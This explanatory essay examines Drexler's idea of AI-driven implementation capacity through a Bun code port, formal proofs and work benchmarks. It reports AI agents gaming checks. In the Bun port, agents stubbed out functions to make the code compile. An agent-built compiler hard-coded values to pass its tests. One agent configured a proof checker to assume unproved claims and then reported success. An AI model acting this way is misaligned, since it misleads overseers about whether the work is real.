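# General implementation capacity from advanced AI and what it means for economic and strategic power

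## What general implementation capacity means

General implementation capacity is the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. Eric Drexler gave it this name in *The Platform*, an essay about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would let people do. A society with a great deal of this capacity could decide to build a new kind of power grid and soon have it working, while a society with little might have only drawings or a prototype, or face a ten-year wait for transformers from the only factory that makes them. Drexler expects AI to increase this capacity enormously, and many of his conclusions about wealth and war depend on that prediction.

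Drexler is a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and previously worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. According to his *About the Author* page, his earlier work, beginning with a 1981 paper, was on molecular systems engineering, and he published his MIT doctoral research as a book on molecular machinery and manufacturing. His engineering background shows in how he writes about AI, in terms of workflows, costs and bottlenecks. He recommends this vocabulary partly because people can use it to discuss very large changes without first settling whether a wilful superintelligent machine is possible.

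He divides the work into five stages, which together form the implementation workflow:

- Design: generating alternatives and judging between them.
- Development: building prototypes, testing them and changing the design until it works.
- Production: making the physical product.
- Deployment: getting the system to the people who will use it and fitting it into what they already have.
- Adaptation: changing the system in the light of experience.

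Drexler calls the boundaries between the stages soft. The stages overlap, and someone also has to design, develop, build and put into service the production line itself. His wording has also changed slightly. In *The Platform*, humans have the ability, and AI helps them build "complex sociotechnical systems", meaning systems made of people and institutions as well as machines. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his thinking, defines capacity as an end-to-end ability without specifying whose it is.

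### Intelligence as a resource

The definition rests on Drexler's view that intelligence is a resource and that it provides implementation capacity. He notes that "intelligence" can mean the ability to learn, as when we call a child intelligent, or the ability to do things, as when we call an adult intelligent. People have both abilities, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a model, then freezing it and putting it to work without further learning. They can copy the frozen model across thousands of machines and combine it with other models in different roles. Drexler therefore sees AI as a resource people can draw on, whereas much of the older literature expected an entity with plans of its own.

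If Drexler is right, the owner of the pool can allocate it. An engineering firm could put most of its AI into testing prototypes this month and into monitoring finished products the next. But he does not say how much capacity a given amount of machine intelligence provides, including when the factory does not exist yet or when the only way to learn whether a material lasts twenty years is to wait. It could be a great deal or very little, and it could differ between industries.

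Like Drexler, the research organisation Epoch AI thinks this step deserves more attention. Its *The missing half of AI futurism debates* responds to the familiar claim that a few years after AI research is automated, the world will fill with nanotechnology, near-light-speed spacecraft and Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors around a star). It quotes Ajeya Cotra as an example, who expects such technologies "a year or two into this process", and calls for harder thought about what it takes to build them.

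### From AI services to the hypercapable world

The idea grew out of an argument about superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) to replace the standard picture of the time, in which a single artificial agent improves itself until it outperforms people at everything. He began by arguing that if advances in AI gradually let people automate or speed up every human task, those advances will also speed up AI research, because the parts of it that machines do not yet do are human tasks. Developers can use each new tool to make the next one, so no machine has to rewrite itself.

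Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs in bounded time with bounded resources. His favourite example is translation. Knowing chemistry helps in translating a chemistry textbook, and a translation system could in principle know more chemistry, history and psychology than any human. It would still take in one string of characters and return another. CAIS also includes agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals, such as self-driving cars. They are products that some customers need, but progress does not depend on them.

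Each service has a bounded job, so generality comes from the whole range of services, as long as that range includes the service of developing new ones. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the role that "general" plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI). When a listener asked what he meant by calling the services "asymptotically" comprehensive, he admitted that he was probably abusing the term. He meant that the range of services keeps widening and their level of skill keeps rising.

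The 2019 report already contains most of the later workflow. Drexler's list of tasks in service development includes interpreting requests, suggesting implementations, building and testing systems, monitoring them in use and upgrading them. The list omits manufacturing, which is natural for software because copying it costs almost nothing. *The Platform* puts production in the middle of the sequence and widens the subject from AI systems to complex systems of any kind. *Rethinking Our Options*, the essay that introduces Drexler's newsletter *AI Prospects*, mentions fields ranging from renewable energy infrastructure to military systems. The extension to physical things makes the concept relevant to national power, but it is also the hardest part of the argument to support, because factories and power lines can't be copied the way software can.

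*The Platform* is undated, but Drexler most likely published it in the first half of 2024. It isn't among the essays from 22 June 2024 to 9 June 2025 in the archive of his *AI Prospects*, and in it he promises to say more about the stages in later posts. He has since reworked and renamed the sequence, and the exact day remains uncertain. Later essays covered flawless software (June 2024), how AI gets around obstacles (January 2025) and the case against betting on winning an AI arms race (May 2025).

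In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler tries to connect twenty-seven articles he wrote over two years. The essay is undated, but it refers to "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", which Keith Henson (2025) forwarded to a mailing list on the day it was published, 21 November 2025. The essay therefore dates from the end of 2025 or from 2026. Drexler defines a hypercapable world as one in which people can quickly develop and scale solutions to very many complex problems. The term describes only what people could do, so such a world could still be badly governed or at war. Drexler also argues that people can steer very capable AI through structured workflows and that the prospect of abundance changes what rival states should want, but the concept of capacity doesn't depend on either argument.

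### Neighbouring concepts

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine, or a type of machine, that can match people across most mental work, whereas implementation capacity belongs to a whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations. Drexler's example is spaceflight, in which spacecraft reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything about the project and no unified agent controls it. Conversely, a country might have a brilliant machine in a data centre and still be unable to build a railway.

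Electricity is the textbook general-purpose technology, an input that nearly every industry can use. But when a mill owner switched from steam to electric power, somebody still had to rearrange the machines to take advantage of it. General implementation capacity is the ability to carry out that kind of rearrangement repeatedly and in many industries. In this usage, AI is the general-purpose technology, and a society gains implementation capacity if it learns to build with AI.

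Industrial capacity is the ability to produce goods for which factories already exist. In a footnote to *The Platform*, Drexler mentions a type of assembly machine that can put together more than 300 million units a year of a single product and can do nothing else. A factory full of these machines has a great deal of industrial capacity, but it can't make a different product until someone designs new machines. The word "general" refers to the speed of that change.

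State capacity, finally, is a government's ability to carry out its own policies. A tax authority that reliably collects income tax from every employer in the country has high state capacity, even though it could not design a turbine. These capacities depend on one another, because deployment often needs permits and production needs factories. But economists can count tonnes of steel, and political scientists can at least use tax revenue as a rough proxy for state capacity. Drexler gives no unit for implementation capacity, so anyone testing whether it is growing has to look for indirect signs, such as the time and money a comparable project takes to go from first sketch to routine use.

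### A conditional method

Drexler asks what follows if AI keeps advancing. In *The Platform*, he uses "AI can" as shorthand for what AI can eventually do as it becomes more capable and more general, and he treats "when" as secondary to "what" and "whether". In the later synthesis, he describes his method as assuming that an outcome has been achieved and reasoning backwards to what it would have required. He writes that participants weigh options, and he leaves predictions and odds to spectators.

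There is a decent argument for this approach. A defence ministry can ask what it would do with a technology without knowing when it will arrive, and the answer may take years to prepare. But the framework gives little guidance on the order in which capabilities arrive. If AI sped up design ten years before production, the world would spend a decade with more excellent plans than its factories could carry out. A government would want to prepare for that differently than if both sped up together.

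Drexler does not always keep his claims conditional. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says he is not making predictions, but he also writes that bottlenecks that seem binding will often be broken and that AI will yield rock-solid software. Those are forecasts, even without dates, and they need evidence like any other forecast.

### How readers have received the framework

The 2019 report received a friendly early review, *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. The reviewer was glad to find the report at a time when writing on AI risk had become denser and, to the reviewer, less interesting.

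Owen Cotton-Barratt makes the case for the later essays in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He has followed Drexler's writing on AI for more than a decade and finds that many other views of the future feel hollow in comparison. He values Drexler's refusal to imagine advanced AI as a person, as well as particular ideas such as the possibility that a hard bottleneck gets bypassed. He thinks Drexler mainly wants to make readers aware of what they could build, not to predict how people will build AI systems or prescribe how they should.

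Cotton-Barratt also warns that the writing is abstract and dense and leaves some questions unaddressed. These include when people would want agents even though other systems can do so much, what happens to economic concentration if only a few players can afford the largest models, which effects come first, and how a hypercapable world might go badly wrong. He would also like to know where the path branches and what technical or policy work would help. These are serious gaps in a theory with consequences for power, and the question about concentration bears directly on who will hold the capacity.

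Commenters on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Drexler's essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* was also posted, were much less patient with it. One complained of vague metaphors "that fail to explain anything mechanistically", and another asked whether an AI had written it. Drexler had disclosed in the essay that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, identified and summarised the core of the series, and that he then steered the revisions and edited the result.

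Some of the complaints are matters of taste, but others are valid. One reader objected to Drexler's claim that optimisation means minimising resource consumption, since a salesman who optimises is trying to maximise sales. The claim is wrong as a general statement but defensible in context, where Drexler is discussing bounded tasks with a budget and a deadline. Readers have to infer that qualification themselves. Cotton-Barratt took the reaction as strong evidence that the essay is a poor place to start, and he changed his recommendation slightly.

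Critics have also questioned Drexler's record as a forecaster, citing thirty-year predictions that seven futurists made in 1995. By their account Drexler came last, having expected that by 2026 the world would have full molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. His defenders reply that in 1986 he foresaw a global hypertext system within about a decade, and that he has almost entirely stopped giving dates. This is a reasonable defence of his definition of capacity, which contains no date. It is a weaker defence of his confidence that obstacles will be overcome, because that depends on judging how readily engineering achieves what is possible, and in 1995 he got such judgements badly wrong. He still lists atomically precise manufacturing among the longer-term prospects.

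The most serious criticism of CAIS concerns foundation models, which hardly existed when Drexler wrote it. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts cheaply to many tasks. Some readers took the 2019 report to mean that developers would train a separate system for each task, and that automation would spread gradually from the cheap tasks to the expensive ones. In 2023, a critic used invented figures to show how foundation models change this. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating ten tasks then costs $10 trillion, and companies work through them slowly. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten together cost only $1.009 trillion. Automation would therefore advance very little for a long time, and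 then many tasks would become affordable to automate at once.

The same economics concentrate the development of such models in a few firms, and a flaw in one base model can pass to everything built on it. The critic regarded this as an update to CAIS and accepted much of the rest. The 2019 text also contains a partial defence. Drexler argues there that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow job, which fairly describes a general model that a company uses to answer insurance queries.

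His more recent essays stress specialisation again. He argues that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role in a larger system, and he cites a 2024 observation from Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly come from compound systems with several components. Concentration is still a worry when developers build products this way, because components that all call the same base model share its faults, and whoever controls access to that model can cut them all off.

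## What AI changes at each stage, from design to adaptation

Suppose a company wants to build a low-cost water-purification unit and install it in ten countries. It allows 15 weeks for design, 25 each for development, production and deployment, and 10 for a first round of adaptation, or 100 weeks in all. The project and its times are invented, and a real company would let the stages overlap, but the example helps show which parts of the work AI could take over.

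### Design

The company starts with a goal, a price limit and whatever it knows about the water, the power supply and the rules in each country. Today engineers would talk to future users, choose between filters, ultraviolet lamps and chemical treatment, calculate flow rates and argue about cost. They would then produce a specification, drawings and a parts list.

AI can do much of this, because most of it consists of reading, calculating and comparing. A model can read ten countries' drinking-water rules in the original languages and compare several hundred combinations of pump, membrane and lamp. In *The Platform*, Drexler also expects AI to help people define what they want, by questioning them until a loose wish becomes a specification with measurable criteria. But if nobody has sampled the wells in one district, the company may install a unit that is excellent at killing bacteria where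 the problem is arsenic.

Protein design is Drexler's example of a technical obstacle that AI has already overcome. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Designers have to find a chain that will fold into the shape they want. Generative models now produce candidate shapes and matching chains, and other models filter out those that probably won't fold properly. Our company could in principle use these models to look for a protein that binds to arsenic.

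In *The Bypass Principle*, his essay on how AI gets around obstacles, Drexler writes that AI has overtaken the older methods, but he cites no experiment. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry did recognize the field, going to David Baker for computational protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AI. But the prize doesn't show that any particular molecule works. A laboratory would still have to make the arsenic-binding protein and find out whether it works in dirty water at a price the company can afford.

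### Development

Next the company builds prototypes, runs water through them and changes the design until it works. AI can plan the tests, write the control software and look for patterns in the results, while technicians do the plumbing and diagnose leaks. The stage should end with a working design and enough evidence to satisfy a regulator. The main difficulty is time, because a membrane that clogs after eight months will look fine throughout a 25-week programme. Engineers can speed up the wear by using dirtier water, but then they have to know that the test predicts how the membrane will perform in ordinary use.

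Software developers can often get their answers much sooner, as the port of Bun shows. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many memory errors before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer supervising the work.

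Sumner began by discussing with Claude for about three hours how to turn Zig patterns into Rust ones, and the discussion became a written guide. After a trial on three files, he had as many as 64 copies of Claude work on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and Claude worked through those and then through the failures in Bun's existing tests. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms.

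The agents also made mistakes that he had to catch. They overwrote one another's files within two minutes of starting. When he told them to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the difficult functions with empty placeholders. He generally corrected the instructions and reran the process, leaving the individual lines of code to the agents.

Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, though nobody tested this. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in making the port look good. His account is more credible for listing 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), all since fixed. One came from a check that runs in every version of a Zig program but that Rust leaves out of the finished version. The port had kept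 a necessary step inside the check, so Rust left that out too.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same tests had failed to catch the old bugs. If they were too weak to clean up the Zig code, he sees no reason to trust them with a million lines of new code that nobody has reviewed. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he isn't neutral either. His point about the tests is fair, and the 19 regressions support it. But Sumner was using them mainly to check that a copy behaved like the original, which is easier than showing that a program has no bugs. The Rust compiler also gave the new code a check that the old code never had, and Sumner read much of the two versions side by side.

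The method may not apply widely. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, Gergely writes that it needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot of money without knowing the result. He comments on Sumner's account and did not repeat the work.

An automated laboratory is meant to run a similar loop for physical research. Software chooses an experiment, robots mix and heat the samples, instruments measure the product, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported making dozens of compounds this way in 17 days. Outside chemists disputed whether the compounds were new and whether the software had identified them correctly. Our company could use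 such a laboratory to try hundreds of membrane coatings, but it would likewise have to check how well each measurement predicts a coating's performance over a year in a village pump.

### Why software is ahead

Bun's developers could run more than a million checks, change the code and run them all again the same day. A failed attempt used some computing time, and they could restore the earlier version at once. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports on AI agents that wrote security software for him and concludes that an agent can only achieve what it receives feedback on. This need for feedback explains the pattern better than the idea that models happen to be good at code.

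Even when feedback is easy to get, it has to test for the right thing. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions) that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile the Linux operating system, but it contained fixed values inserted to pass its tests, and de Moura expects it to fail on other programs.

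Once the work involves physical materials, customers or the law, each trial costs more and takes longer. A cracked prototype has to be replaced, and a customer who has had two bad pumps may refuse a third. A water authority won't consider the same application a thousand times while the company learns what the authority wants. AI can still help people make fewer, better attempts by simulating the pump or predicting the authority's questions, but someone eventually has to check the simulation against a real pump.

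### Production

To start production, the company needs materials, tools and reliable suppliers as well as a tested design. For 25 weeks its staff negotiate prices, order moulds, set up an assembly line and remove faulty units from it. AI can simplify parts so that they need fewer moulds, write programs for the machine tools and spot cracked housings in camera images. Drexler expects further savings from AI-designed machines that do one job faster and more cheaply than a robot. A machine that makes only one kind of valve has to make a great many to pay for itself, so whether the company would benefit depends on its sales.

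Mistakes also become expensive here. A wrong measurement found in a drawing takes an afternoon to correct, but one in a mould can spoil several thousand housings. If the only supplier of a suitable membrane has no stock until autumn, better software on the assembly line won't make the membrane arrive sooner.

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that in five weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions, he directed a small group of AI agents from application code to a finished processor design, which he submitted to a shared manufacturing run. He writes that no human wrote any of the code describing the chip's circuits. The account is his own, and the five weeks don't include manufacturing, so it is good evidence that AI can get designs to factories faster, but not that the factories then work faster. If many more people can produce a chip design in five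 weeks, the queue for manufacturing could even get longer.

### Deployment

The company now has a warehouse full of units and needs to get them working in ten countries. People clear them through customs, apply to the water authorities, hire installers and teach somebody in each place to change the filter. Drexler thinks AI will eventually do most of this, including transport and setup, and that users will need little training when machines can explain how to operate them. For now, AI can most easily take over the translation and paperwork.

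*The Bypass Principle* adds two ways around slow regulation. Companies can use AI to design products that comply from the start, and they can move some work to countries whose rules suit it better. Designing for compliance would help our company a great deal, but moving abroad would be useless for the unit itself, which has to stand in a particular village and satisfy whoever regulates the water there. Even with every permit, the project fails if the villagers dislike the taste and go back to the river.

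According to Sumner, every release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has contained the new Rust version of Bun since 17 June 2026. The typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and hardly anyone noticed any other change. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a blog on AI, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that was not yet on general release, which supports the claim that Anthropic had made the switch. The startup times come from Anthropic's own data.

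This deployment was about as easy as deployment gets, because Anthropic owned both programs and needed no installers or permits. Other Bun users had to wait for a stable version until 20 August, when Willison noted its release, 14 weeks after Sumner merged the port. The developers also added many new features in those weeks, so the port can't account for the whole delay. Still, the 11 days that made the project famous were a small part of the time the port took to reach ordinary users.

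### Adaptation

In the last 10 weeks, the company learns how the units behave in use from sensor readings, repair records and complaints, and its engineers decide what to change. AI can monitor every unit continuously, detect that the pumps in one region are wearing out early and suggest a cause. If the remedy is a change to the control software, the company could send it out that week. If the pump needs a new housing, the work goes back through development and production, which Drexler's account of this stage allows for. AI will also miss problems the company doesn't record, such as a plastic taste in the water, which a flow sensor can't detect.

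Prisma, a company that hosts customers' applications, has published an account of adaptation in software. Its service pauses idle applications and wakes them when they are needed. Under the old version of Bun, a woken application could keep treating dead database connections as live, so new requests waited forever without an error message. Prisma's engineers found that the Rust version recovered. The old version also had a memory fault. In a public test that read the same file repeatedly, it passed 900 mebibytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 mebibytes over 4,096 rounds.

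The best outside evidence that the port improved anything comes from Prisma. Prisma is a satisfied customer, and Sumner quotes its praise in his announcement, but it ran the connection tests itself, for its own purposes, and anyone can repeat the memory test. It claims only that the failures it kept running into had gone away.

People did most of the diagnosis in that case. They noticed a failure in daily use, reduced it to a small example, reported it and tested the next version. Bun's developers have automated part of this process. A program continuously feeds unusual input to Bun's parsers and passes any failure to Claude, which proposes a fix for a human to review. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes. The release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), which came two weeks after the stable release, list 202 fixed issues, but that total covers all of Bun and so can't be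 used to judge the port.

A programmer in Berlin can reproduce a fault that appeared on a server in Virginia, but if a pump fails in one of our ten countries, someone may have to travel there and open it.

### Code that comes with a proof

The water unit's control software must never open the outlet valve while the ultraviolet lamp is off. Engineers could test a thousand situations and still miss one where it does, but a mathematical proof would cover every situation the software can encounter. Programmers have used formal methods to write such proofs for decades, but the proofs take rare expertise and a lot of time, so few products have them.

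Drexler hopes AI will remove that cost. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, his essay on flawless software, he proposes that AI write the code and its proof together. A small, simple program then accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This also makes the task well suited to training, because failed attempts use only computing time and each success provides a reliable example for the next model. He adds that the approach works only if the specification is correct and the hardware meets its own specification.

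A proof about zlib, a widely used compression library, shows what such a guarantee looks like. De Moura, who created the proof language Lean, reports that a colleague had Claude convert zlib to Lean with very little guidance and prove this statement:

*decompress(compress(data, level)) = data*, for every compression level and all data smaller than one gibibyte.

Tests could not establish that, because there are too many possible files. De Moura has an interest in Lean's success, but Lean's checker accepted the proof. He also concedes that zlib is simpler than a database and far from a complete set of proven software.

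In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* tested whether models could produce both code and proof from a specification. Max Tegmark, one of the researchers, gives the success rates in *Provably Safe AI* as 27% in Lean and 44% in Rust. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) set a harder test, with 43 whole software projects whose many parts had to fit together. The best agent finished 27 projects and proved 87.3% of the individual requirements, but on the hardest projects it failed to find the shared facts that the remaining proofs depended on. Ten projects were not finished by any agent. Each agent had only 90 minutes, and newer models have appeared since, so the result probably understates what is possible now.

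Teams that allowed more time report larger results. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a JavaScript engine that agents wrote in four weeks under one researcher, with proofs down to the machine code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that agents produced 1.6 million lines of proof for a small operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the verification company Theorem, reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. These proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). In each case, the people who did the work also reported the results. Proof checkers test such results much more strictly than most self-reported work is tested, but they check only the properties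 that someone chose to state.

Philipp's project shows how errors can get past a proof checker. His agents wrote a collection of cryptographic and networking software, and the checker confirmed 49,280 separate claims about it. In a single comparison that he calls illustrative, one component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks. He puts the time saving at roughly 40-fold, or 20-fold once he counts reviewing and preparing the agents' instructions. For the networking programs, the proofs ruled out only certain kinds of runtime error. In one program, an agent had swapped two values used to derive an encryption key. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the values as something to prove. The two computers completed their initial handshake correctly, but the first encrypted message came out wrong.

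Agents will also cheat here if they can. One of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some claims, so it set the checker to assume them and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found a similar tendency to weaken the statement until it could be proved, and recommends that human experts audit every specification.

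The remaining difficulty is mostly in the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested this on real software faults. Agents gained nothing from writing their own specifications, but when the researchers gave them correct ones, the share of faults repaired rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the proof system. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, also think the bottleneck has moved to specification (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). Drexler anticipated this problem and expects AI to help people write specifications through conversation, diagrams and simulated behaviour. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously right as the specification for a fast one. This works for compression, where everyone agrees on the right answer.

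The right answer is harder to define for the water unit. Engineers could prove that the valve stays shut whenever the lamp sensor reads zero. But an old lamp may keep glowing after it has become too weak to kill bacteria, and the sensor will still give a normal reading. Someone has to know this about lamps and include it in the specification.

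## How many kinds of task AI can take on

A claim like "AI can do 40% of office work" could mean that a model has produced acceptable work of that kind at least once, that it does so reliably, that it costs less than a person, or that firms actually use it. Suppose the company with the water-purification unit asks an AI model to fill in a water authority's application form. The model might get it right once in a demonstration and then get it wrong half the time. It might nearly always get it right but need so much checking that a clerk would be cheaper. Or it might be good and cheap, and the company might still use the clerk. Researchers measure these four things in different ways, and their results differ widely.

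### Whether AI can do the task at all

Early studies estimated how many tasks AI could take on without testing a model on them. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. It counted a task as "exposed" if human raters or GPT-4 judged that a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering its quality. It estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. These figures give a rough idea of which jobs AI might affect. But exposure doesn't necessarily mean job loss, since a lawyer who drafts letters twice as fast can still be employed. The raters were also often guessing about software that hadn't been built yet.

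OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on producing finished work in 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human's without being told which was which, and each comparison took them over an hour.

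On OpenAI's GDPval test, the best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT‑5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI developed both the test and the highest-scoring model, so outside checks are useful. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own adaptation of GDPval, found that GPT‑6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo formula, a 45-point gap means graders would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. So a newer model can be worse at this kind of work, even if it is better at most other things.

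*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can do to a standard that a client would accept. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it uses 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed, in a median of 11.5 hours and for a median price of $200. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Trained evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

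When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than a year later. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT‑5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude, untextured model that didn't match the picture.

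GPT‑5.5 has results on several of these tests, including OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks that the next part of this section describes. Its scores differ enormously:

| Test | What counts as success | GPT‑5.5 | Highest published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert rates the work as good as a professional's, or better | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | The agent completes every part of a long computer task | 13.0% | 44.3% |
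| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the freelance project | 6.3% | 15.8% |

The kind of work is part of the explanation. GDPval mostly involves documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the instructions contain everything the model needs. Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate professional software and inspect what it has made. In the early results, evaluators most often rejected work because it was amateurish (45.6% of failures) or incomplete (35.7%), and some work had more than one fault. I wouldn't rely on either benchmark alone to estimate how much office work AI can do.

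Results also vary between fields. In the tests listed on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, the best agents pass 46.0% of the legal workflows, 30.5% of the insurance underwriting decisions, 25.1% of the financial workflows and 15.8% of the tasks that involve building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Some of that variation probably comes from the tests, since nobody has matched them for difficulty. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 long professional tasks across 55 sub-industries, the leading agents pass a little under half.

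In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied how the range of tasks AI can do grows, using over 60,000 evaluations they collected from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. They found that models mostly improve gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of suddenly mastering one narrow group of tasks after another. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding may not hold for animation or product design.

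### How often it succeeds

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures reliability with the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

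Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. Those two numbers fit a simple formula:

*odds of success = 60 / task length in minutes*

The odds of success are even for a 60-minute task and four to one, or 80%, for a 15-minute task. A 99% success rate requires odds of 99 to one, which gives a task length of about 36 seconds. METR's data can't support so precise a forecast at such a high success rate, but the calculation shows that a 50% horizon is of little use to a company that needs work to be right almost every time.

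The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons can also be wider. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. By May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests reliability on 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds the receipts in an email account, matches them with bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it before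 submitting.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in full. Agents generally clicked the right buttons and wrote working code. They failed because they forgot a condition, missed a message, guessed when they should have asked or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

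Scores have risen quickly since then. Snorkel AI now lists Claude Opus 5 as completing 44.33% of tasks, with 77.67% partial credit. A second entry for the same model at the same effort setting shows 31.43%, with no explanation for the difference, so the top score is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra, but that is partial credit on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Opus 5 runs that earned about 73% partial credit on the full set completed only a third of the tasks, so Astra may also have left many tasks unfinished.

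Longer tasks were much harder for the earlier agents. GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that took people less than 45 minutes, and none that took more than 163 minutes. Models also did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe a short piece of music. Length seems to be a useful guide to difficulty within a field like programming, where a longer task usually has more steps that can go wrong, but the kind of steps matters more when comparing very different kinds of work.

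Scores can also depend on the grader. Human experts judging GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge calibrated on older models gave GPT‑5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.3% it got from people, though the AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order. On a benchmark of business workflows from the software company Zapier, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra and Artificial Analysis gets 69% with its own implementation, but both put Astra well ahead of GPT‑5.6 Sol. These tests are better for ranking models than for measuring what share of work a model can do.

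### When it is worth using

In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company estimates that models complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. It adds that this leaves out the human work of checking and correcting the results. That work usually decides whether a company saves any money. A company should use AI when

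*M + R + (1 − p) × F < H*

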